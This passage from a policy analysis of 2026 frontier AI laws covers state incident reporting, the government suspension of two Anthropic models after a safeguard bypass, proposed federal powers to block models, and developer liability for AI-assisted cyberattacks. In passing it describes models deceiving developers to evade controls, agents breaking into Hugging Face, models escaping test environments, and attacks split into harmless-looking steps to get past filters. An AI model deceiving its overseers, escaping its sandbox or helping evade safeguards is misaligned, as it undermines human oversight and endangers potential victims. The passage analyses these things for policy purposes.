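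The rules for reporting incidents are narrow. California's cover four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. New York and Illinois copied the list.

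OpenAI would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face only if it injured someone, caused more than $1 billion in damage, or involved the agents deceiving OpenAI itself, and lawyers could argue over whether they had. The first version of New York's law would have covered the break-in more easily. Its list of incidents included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and the critical failure of a technical control, if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Officials could probably learn most from near misses like this, but the laws may not require developers to report them.

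### The case for process and disclosure

Supporters of these laws think states should not yet prescribe safeguards. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so governments should begin by making developers disclose what they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. According to the study, SB 53 eases the dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management while making them disclose the evidence behind it.

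The reasoning is that officials don't know which safeguards work, while developers know or can find out more cheaply. On this reasoning, a developer that has to write down, publish and follow its methods will choose reasonably good ones, and officials will learn enough from the disclosures to write stricter rules later if they need them.

The claim about officials is mostly right. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that outside researchers can buy cars and medical devices, take them apart and test them using public science, but can't reproduce the largest AI models. Trade secrecy also hides how companies build those models. Still, outsiders who get access can learn quickly. In one brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

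Developers know more than officials, but they still may not know enough. Hadfield points out that nobody has a scientific understanding of why these models work or which capabilities will appear as they grow. OpenAI has made a similar admission, warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

The weakest step is the one about what developers will choose. In the subscription example, the developer makes $400 a sale without the safeguard and $300 with it, and a duty to write a framework changes neither figure. However, all three states can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The threat of a fine makes existing promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can still drop an inconvenient promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

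Hadfield proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose each advanced model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks, without having to meet any standard. New York and Illinois require large developers to file statements, but these only have to include names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The statements don't have to describe what the developers' models can do, though officials in both states may ask for more.

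### A weak framework, followed exactly

A developer could write a poor framework and keep to it. The framework could have a section on each of the ten topics but set the threshold for a dangerous cyber capability so high that none of the company's models reaches it. For models below the threshold, it might promise a simple keyword filter and an annual review. The company could then install the filter, hold the review, and accurately describe both in its transparency report.

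In California, the company appears to have broken no rule. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic, follow that description, and make no materially false statements, and the company has done all of this. It must also explain how it incorporates industry best practices, but it could truthfully answer that it adopts very few. New York's requirement of detail would lengthen the document without improving the filter. The new office that administers New York's law can add reporting and publication duties, which would reveal more about the filter but probably could not force the company to replace it.

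Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from documents companies write about themselves to independent verification. The auditor must assess whether the developer substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. A competent auditor would catch a company that promised strong filters and never installed them, but would still pass the company with the keyword filter.

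Europe's law gives officials stronger grounds to act, because it requires a developer to mitigate systemic risks, not just describe its approach to them. If the developer did not join the code of practice, the Commission could find its alternative means of compliance inadequate. New York's original act would have given the attorney general a similar argument, since it required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. Under both standards, however, someone in government has to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, which is the problem process rules were meant to avoid.

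None of the duties in SB 53 requires a developer to take due care. The legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but it did so in the bill's findings. The text therefore gives little support to the more generous reading in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

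A better defense is that the weak framework is public. Customers, journalists and insurers can compare it with a rival's, and a victim's lawyer may be able to use it as evidence, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. The law therefore depends on other people to act on what developers publish. To do that, they must be able to tell a weak framework from a strong one, and like officials, they lack the expertise.

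### The first year of SB 53

Little public information exists about SB 53's first year, partly because it exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, doesn't have to publish its first summary until January 1, 2027, a year after the law took effect. The summary will combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so it may not show which developers had incidents.

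The developers' own publications are easier to see, though they can't show what SB 53 changed. OpenAI and Anthropic released long safety documents with Astra and Fable 5, including unfavorable results, and SB 53 allows such a document to serve as the transparency report. But the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what the large companies already claim to do. A fairer test would look at a developer that published little before 2026, or one that wanted to drop a commitment and now had to explain why.

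A law like this matters more for less careful companies than for the most careful ones, for whom critics may be right to call it paper compliance. The legislature found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. A legal duty also keeps a careful company reporting when competition gets harder.

Ziosi and colleagues' study offers guidance on implementing SB 53 and does not assess compliance. It appeared in November 2026, more than a year after the governor signed the law, and still treats basic choices as open: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The study calls the law a critical first step and concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The second recommendation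 seems more urgent, given how narrow the list of reportable incidents is.

Some of the people who worked on the study have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, went to OpenAI. Readers may want to discount their approval of a law that leaves so much to the companies, though these moves don't make their judgment wrong.

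The clearest effect of SB 53 so far has been on other legislatures. New York and Illinois copied most of it before anyone had evidence that it reduced harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Thresholds that age

All three state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning. This threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities with less computing. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the state laws however good it is at breaking into computers, although it would be well above Europe's threshold.

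Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended version dropped this provision. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

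The revenue threshold creates a different gap. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but doesn't need a safety framework. California's penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, those above the revenue threshold, so the state has few ways to enforce the duties this company does have.

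Computing power is still a useful threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it more easily than a claim about capability. Hadfield adds that her proposed threshold marks the point where governments stop understanding the models, which is not necessarily where the danger begins. This is a strong argument for making the developers of the largest models disclose what they know. It is a weaker argument for using computing power to decide who needs safeguards, because an attacker can misuse a dangerous model regardless of how much computing power went into training it.

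Because California's definitions may become outdated, its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update them. But only the legislature can change them, and passing a new statute can take a year or more, longer than the months it takes for a new model to arrive.

### Differing state rules

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told lawmakers that a patchwork of state AI rules would be confusing and costly and would hurt the country in its competition with China. His evidence, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, includes more than 1,000 pending AI bills, but that count covers AI bills of every kind, and very few resemble SB 53. Levi and colleagues also describe Illinois's law as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite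 conclusion, that the three laws are "substantially harmonized" and amount to a national standard in practice.

For now, the texts of the laws support Davis Wright Tremaine's view. The three states use the same thresholds, cover the same ten topics and define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest version everywhere. It can write one detailed framework, report every incident within 72 hours, and hire one auditor. It will also have to file ownership statements every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of each state's costs of administering its law. These costs are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and none of the requirements calls for a different model in each state.

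The states' rules could still diverge. New York's office can add reporting duties without new legislation, and each state's officials will interpret the shared wording separately. Connecticut has already passed a narrower law covering internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. All three states with frontier laws let developers follow a suitable federal standard for incident reporting instead, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits. Congress had not passed such a standard by late November 2026.

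## Permission to sell: approvals, licenses and suspensions

A developer that obeys the state laws can sell its model even if officials think the model is dangerous. In 2026 Congress debated whether to give the government the power to block such sales. In June, before Congress had decided, the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both off the market for 18 days.

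### Approval, licensing and withdrawal

Approval rules come in two forms. Approval before sale means nobody may buy a model until an authority has agreed to its release, as with medicines. A withdrawal power lets the developer start selling when it likes, but an authority can later order it to stop. A license covers the company instead of the product, so a licensed AI company could in principle release a new model without asking anyone, just as a licensed bank can usually offer a new kind of account.

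With each power, officials can make the mistake of allowing a sale that should not happen or stopping one that should. In the subscription example, a sale leaves society $600 better off if the $100 safeguard works and $1,200 worse off if it is useless. If the developer would sell 100,000 subscriptions in the first month, wrongly allowing that month's sales would cost society $120 million, and wrongly stopping them would cost $60 million. Officials who want the best result on average should therefore refuse only if they think the chance that the safeguard is useless is more than one in three.

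Officials will seldom be able to quantify that chance, so it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. If a model needs approval before sale, the developer has to show that it is safe enough, and the model stays off the market when the evidence is unclear. Under a withdrawal power, sales continue unless the authority shows that the model is too dangerous. A license applicant has to show that it is competent and honest, but once it has the license, the authority usually needs a reason to take it away.

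A mistake in licensing a company has larger effects than a mistake in approving a single model, because the license covers everything the company sells. A careless company that gets a license can release several bad models before anyone reviews the company again. Revoking the license would stop sales of the company's harmless products along with the dangerous one, so officials may be reluctant to do it.

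Officials also hear more about mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals. A hospital will complain if a gang attacks it using an approved model, but it will never know if a refused model would have found the flaw first.

A withdrawal power is of little use against an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. An authority that wants to influence decisions about such a model needs the power to do so before the model is released.

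### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on June 9. That day a member of the UK's AI Security Institute announced that his team had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The Wall Street Journal instead traced the government's alarm to Amazon, whose researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could help in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about the researchers' findings.

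David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no easy way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

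The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The order came three days after the launch, which shows that a government can act quickly against a model already on sale. But the government saved some time by giving less justification for its decision. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

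Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Export law was an awkward basis for it, because a weakness in a safeguard is dangerous in anyone's hands, and the order left Anthropic free to keep selling Fable 5, unchanged, to Americans, including criminals. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Anthropic had lifted the relevant safeguards on that model for vetted customers. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if officials objected to foreigners having the capability at all, but much less sense if they were worried about the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

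The effects were far broader than the stated problem. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Anthropic called the weakness minor, said rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shared it, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

If Sacks's account is right, the government can fairly reply that it first asked for something narrower. A seller that refuses to fix its product has little reason to complain when officials use a cruder measure. Whether the fix was worth demanding depends on how serious the weakness was, and outsiders have seen little of the evidence. A law written for the purpose could have let officials suspend Fable 5 alone, either for all customers or only for those Anthropic had not vetted.

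### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before the launch. It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call reported. Amodei thought this was too weak. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article was published two days before the government acted against his models.

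The White House finished a framework for the voluntary tests of frontier models in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported. The public therefore had no official text showing what the tests measured or what result would lead officials to object to a release.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute. After the events of June, a developer may not feel free to refuse a test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a survey of the proposals before Congress, says that the Trump administration's practice already amounts to approval before release. If so, developers have to satisfy officials without a published standard or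 a clear way to appeal.

### Who would decide

The federal proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and how much danger that person would have to find.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence | At what threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
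| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The department's own determination, with reports from independent evaluators | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Senate bill in preparation | The federal government, possibly with a role for the courts | Developers' proof of reasonable precautions and tests by government auditors | Undecided in September |
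| Amodei's five principles | Government authorities | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders | "Unacceptable" risk, or safeguards that fall short of the model's abilities |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Secretary of Commerce | Tests by government evaluators working inside the companies | Unacceptable danger |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Reviews by independent organizations | None: every covered model needs approval before release |
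| Jayapal's charter framework | Congress or a new charter authority for companies; federal officials for risky systems | Tests in isolated government facilities | A charter for every AI company, and proof of safety for high-risk systems |
| Casar and Sanders's ban | Congress, by passing the law | Whether a system fits the definition | Matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, or being able to dominate people |

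#### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would mainly require disclosure and audits, but it would also create a withdrawal power. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

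The Secretary could then issue a provisional order restricting a model's development, sale or internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Secretary to first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the evidence and prove that it is adequate. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

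If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic would have had a right to see the government's evidence, but it might not have gotten its models back any sooner. The Secretary could have acted just as fast, and 45 days is two and a half times as long as the actual suspension. The bill also bars courts from hearing an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final order replaces it. A judge may then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

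However, the Secretary would have had to find a much larger danger than any that officials described in public. A model that reveals information useful in cyberattacks doesn't necessarily threaten a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 might not have helped it much, since the bill's exception for publicly accessible information only covers information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

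Like the state laws, the bill considers losses from each incident separately. In the subscription example, a million sales without the safeguard lead to about 1,000 attacks and $2 billion in total losses, but the Secretary could not act because no single attack causes close to $1 billion in losses. The Secretary might be able to act on a 1% chance of one attack causing $1.1 billion in losses, an expected loss of only $11 million, because the bill requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't specify a probability.

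The reporting duties cover much more than the emergency power does. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. A forum analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which the state laws may not require. Officials would learn about many more near misses, but they could not stop a model because of one unless it also pointed to a catastrophe.

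The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but an official who claims a smaller or different risk could argue that the clause doesn't apply and still use export law.

#### Anthropic's three positions

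Anthropic has made three proposals in six months for a power to block models, with different terms. In June it published a framework under which a government agency could block or pull a model that posed unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder.

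In October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a narrower power to suspend models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent billion-dollar danger. The draft would also override some state laws. A spokesperson said that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but its test will stop far fewer models than one that only requires an agency to find the risk unacceptable.

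On November 30 Amodei returned to the broader version in an essay proposing five principles for legislation, which are listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and authorities could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities could also stop a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities.

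For the last principle, Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He preferred a limit tied to safeguards because it gives developers a direct reason to improve those safeguards, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). A cap on computing power would slow careful and careless developers equally.

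Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the October draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was harsher after the November essay. Common Dreams reported that he agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that the October draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, did little of what the essay recommends. Anthropic's support for a bill with the powers the essay recommends would be better evidence of its position than another essay.

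#### Duties of care and approval before release

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill based on a duty of care. It would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were still debating how to involve the courts if the government wanted to block a release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The duty puts the first burden on the developer, but the size of that burden depends on the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish.

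Two newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any covered model's release. The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Utah Republican, would have the government test models itself before the developer uses them internally or sells them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes a separate emergency power for serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the current bills, but they note that while the emergency power would start almost at once, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Developers could release several generations of models in that time.

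Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte formally on the bill. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Neither the revised bill nor the two newer ones would override stronger state laws.

#### Charters and a ban

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed a license modeled on national bank charters. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need one from Congress, and smaller companies from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each charter would need renewal every ten years. That is a long time for a company that replaces its models within months, which is probably why the framework adds federal approval for high-risk systems and lets inspectors order an emergency shutdown.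 Having Congress vote on individual companies seems likely to reward lobbying more than safety. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

Representative Casar and Senator Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under the ban, developers could not get permission by showing that a system is safe. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their summary defines superintelligent AI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that has enough capability to dominate people. This definition will be hard to apply, since a model can far exceed people at finding software flaws and still be worse than them at other work. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, Common Dreams reported.

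None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and overriding a veto would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override.

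### Objections to a power to block models

The Cato Institute objects that the executive branch already has too much discretion, because it can deem a model unfit for release without meeting a threshold or publishing its reasons, and the developer cannot appeal. A president could use this power to punish a company because he dislikes its chatbot's political answers, which would threaten free speech. The June case supports most of the complaint. Cato may overstate how helpless a company is in court, since Anthropic has sued over a separate Pentagon blacklisting, but federal law does limit judicial review of export controls.

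The objection is a better argument for a narrow statute than for giving officials no power. Without a statute, they could still use export law. The FRONTIER Act would meet much of what Cato asks for by requiring a stated threshold, written findings and publication of final orders. Its weak point is the provisional order, which could last six weeks and which the Secretary wouldn't have to publish. A court hearing within a few days would fix that with little risk to public safety if the order stayed in force until then.

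Critics also worry that licenses protect the companies that already have them. A hypothetical review costing $10 million would take 0.1% of a year's revenue from a developer with $10 billion and 10% from one with $100 million. Jayapal's framework has this problem because even small companies would need a charter. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids it by requiring licensed evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model gets no such review, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

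Anthropic's draft raises a different suspicion, that a company will write a threshold it never expects to reach. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from the state laws, which use them to define which risks a developer has to plan for, but planning costs a developer much less than stopping a sale. A high threshold is reasonable for an emergency order issued before the developer has had a hearing. It is harder to defend as the only ground on which the government can ever block a model. Congress could keep it for emergencies and set a lower one for cases where the developer has had notice, time to respond and a chance to fix the safeguard.

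Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make the opposite objection to approval. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case review would let companies continue acting dangerously with official approval. If the burden of proof lay with the developer, an examiner who couldn't tell how dangerous a model would be would have to refuse it. In practice, an examiner facing a trillion-dollar company and impatient customers may well approve it. A power to withdraw models is less exposed to this problem, because leaving a model on the market doesn't certify that it is safe.

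Any delay also keeps a model from people who would use it for defense, as the British hospitals found in June. The harm depends on what they can use instead. A defender who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, but would find fewer flaws if the newer model is as much better as its developer claims. Attackers would keep the tools they already had. An authority can reduce this harm by approving a model for vetted defenders first and for the public later. Anthropic and OpenAI already release their most dangerous functions in roughly that order, so a public review that ran while vetted customers were using the model might add little delay.

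## Liability for harm that can be proved

A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack can sue the developer even if no official had the power to block the model. Courts already have basic rules for such a suit from cases about cars, drugs and careless landlords. But the hospital would have to prove its case, and its biggest difficulty would be that a criminal, rather than the developer, carried out the attack.

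### The elements of a claim

Suppose a customer opens an account under a stolen identity, splits an attack into steps that each look harmless, and uses the model to disable a hospital's computers. Replacing equipment, restoring records and sending patients elsewhere cost the hospital $2 million. The police never find the attacker, so the hospital sues the developer in an American court. The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty, that the developer breached that duty or sold a defective product, that the breach or defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

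A company generally owes reasonable care to anyone its own conduct puts at risk, but it usually has no duty to stop one stranger from hurting another. The developer would call the attacker a stranger it had no duty to control. The hospital would argue that the developer created the risk by selling him the model.

To decide whether there was a breach, judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is careless if

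*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. In the subscription example, the $100 safeguard prevents $1,800 of expected loss per sale, so a developer that left it out was careless.

A developer can't escape liability by showing that its rivals also omitted a precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

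To prove causation, the hospital must show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had taken care. It can easily show this for the $100 safeguard, which stops nine attacks in ten. If the only available safeguard stopped four in ten, it would still prevent $800 of expected loss for $100. But no victim could show that it would more likely than not have saved them, so a developer could leave it out and win every case.

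The hospital also has to show that the attacker used this developer's model, and the best evidence is in the developer's logs. A court can order the developer to hand over the logs once the suit is under way, but the hospital needs some reason to suspect that developer before it sues.

Courts compensate injured people and damaged property more readily than purely financial loss. If a hospital's computers go down, a patient hurt by a delayed operation has the type of injury that courts are used to compensating. In many states, the hospital would find it harder to recover the income it lost during the outage.

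### Three rules for the same attack

Under negligence, the court examines what the developer did, so a developer that had installed the $100 safeguard would probably owe the hospital nothing.

A product liability claim requires a defect in the product. American law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings, and the hospital would most likely allege a defect in design. Many states would require it to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the developer could have sold at an acceptable cost. This test is close to negligence, even though people often call product liability strict, because the hospital would point to the same $100 safeguard. An alternative design may be easier to show when a developer sells one model with two levels of protection. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a victim of an attack made with Mythos could point to Fable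 as the safer design. Anthropic could answer that Fable is useless for the defensive work its vetted customers do.

Under strict liability for a dangerous activity, a plaintiff would not have to show carelessness or a defect. American courts apply this rule to a short list of activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. They probably would not add software sales without a statute.

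The legal scholar Gabriel Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), the bill would make the developer pay if an AI system did something that would be a tort (a wrong for which a victim can sue) if a human did it. This applies only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil's example is a user who asks an agent to start a profitable business and doesn't know that it is stealing identities. The bill wouldn't help the hospital, because the attacker intended the attack.

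### How much care, and how many sales

Even when negligence and strict liability lead a developer to install the same safeguard, they can affect sales differently. Suppose there are 1,000 possible customers, who value a year's access at amounts spread evenly from $500 to $1,500. Competition keeps the price equal to the developer's costs, including any damages it expects to pay. As before, service costs $600 a customer. This example excludes punitive damages, insurance and the cost of lawyers.

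| Rule | Safeguard installed? | Price | Sales | Expected harm to outsiders | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $600 | 900 | $1,800,000 | −$1,395,000 |
| Negligence | Yes | $700 | 800 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $900 | 600 | $120,000 | $180,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the safeguard, which the developer has a reason to install under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the developer stops paying damages once the safeguard is installed, so the price leaves out the $200 of harm that each sale still causes on average. As a result, 200 people buy access that is worth more than $700 to them but less than the $900 it costs society. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for the remaining harm, so the price includes it and those 200 people don't buy access.

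The two rules differ little only if courts can identify every worthwhile precaution. Weil doubts that they can. He points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask only whether AI companies used well-established safety practices.

Suppose the developer's engineers think of new monitoring that costs $50 a sale and would halve the remaining harm, from $200 to $100. Nobody outside the company has heard of it, so no victim will accuse the company of leaving it out. Under negligence, the company therefore saves $50 a sale by not installing it. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm regardless of fault, so installing the monitoring cuts damages by $100 and saves $50 after its cost. This is a strong argument for strict liability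 when a technology's best safeguards may not exist yet.

Under strict liability, a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to patch its computers, though courts can reduce a careless victim's award. The rule also makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders without paying it for benefits to them, such as the added safety when defenders use the model to repair widely used software. If those benefits averaged $150 a sale, the right price in the example would be $750, and strict liability would keep out 150 customers whose purchases were worthwhile.

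### The customer who commits the crime

Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. Modern courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable if the risk of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. In 1970, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant because it had let security lapse in the hallways while crime in the building was rising.

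By this reasoning the hospital has a good argument. A developer installs cyber safeguards because some customers will try to attack people, so it can hardly call an attack unforeseeable when the safeguards are poor. OpenAI's safety document for Astra even predicted that users would split attacks into harmless-looking steps. (Such candor may worry the company's lawyers, and it is one way that liability can work against disclosure.)

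Courts don't hold sellers liable for every crime they could foresee. In 2001 New York's highest court ruled that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in how they marketed their guns, partly because the makers were so remote from the shootings. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use its service. Twitter had given the group the same service it gave everyone else, and knowing in general that bad people used the service was not enough to make it liable.

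A seller is much more likely to be liable if it had a warning about a particular buyer. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has just threatened his wife can be liable for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. AI developers get such warnings because they monitor their customers. Before a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged the alleged shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". It closed the account but didn't alert the police, and a lawsuit alleges that the shooter opened a second one, according to Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026).

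If liability depended only on what a developer actually knew, the developer could avoid liability by not monitoring. Courts can prevent this by treating a failure to monitor as careless when monitoring is cheap and the danger is obvious.

Kierans and colleagues want a broader duty, under which AI companies would remain responsible for misuse. They compare this to the liability of nuclear operators for harm that third parties cause when the operators fail to take adequate security measures. The comparison works well for the theft of model weights, since a developer, like a nuclear plant, has to secure something dangerous. It works less well for sales, because nuclear plants don't sell their fuel to the public, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't guard against each of them as a plant guards against intruders.

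The hospital's case would therefore be strongest if the developer had ignored a warning about the attacker's account or had known that its filter was failing. The hospital would probably lose if the attacker had defeated good safeguards with a new technique.

### The 1998 tobacco settlement

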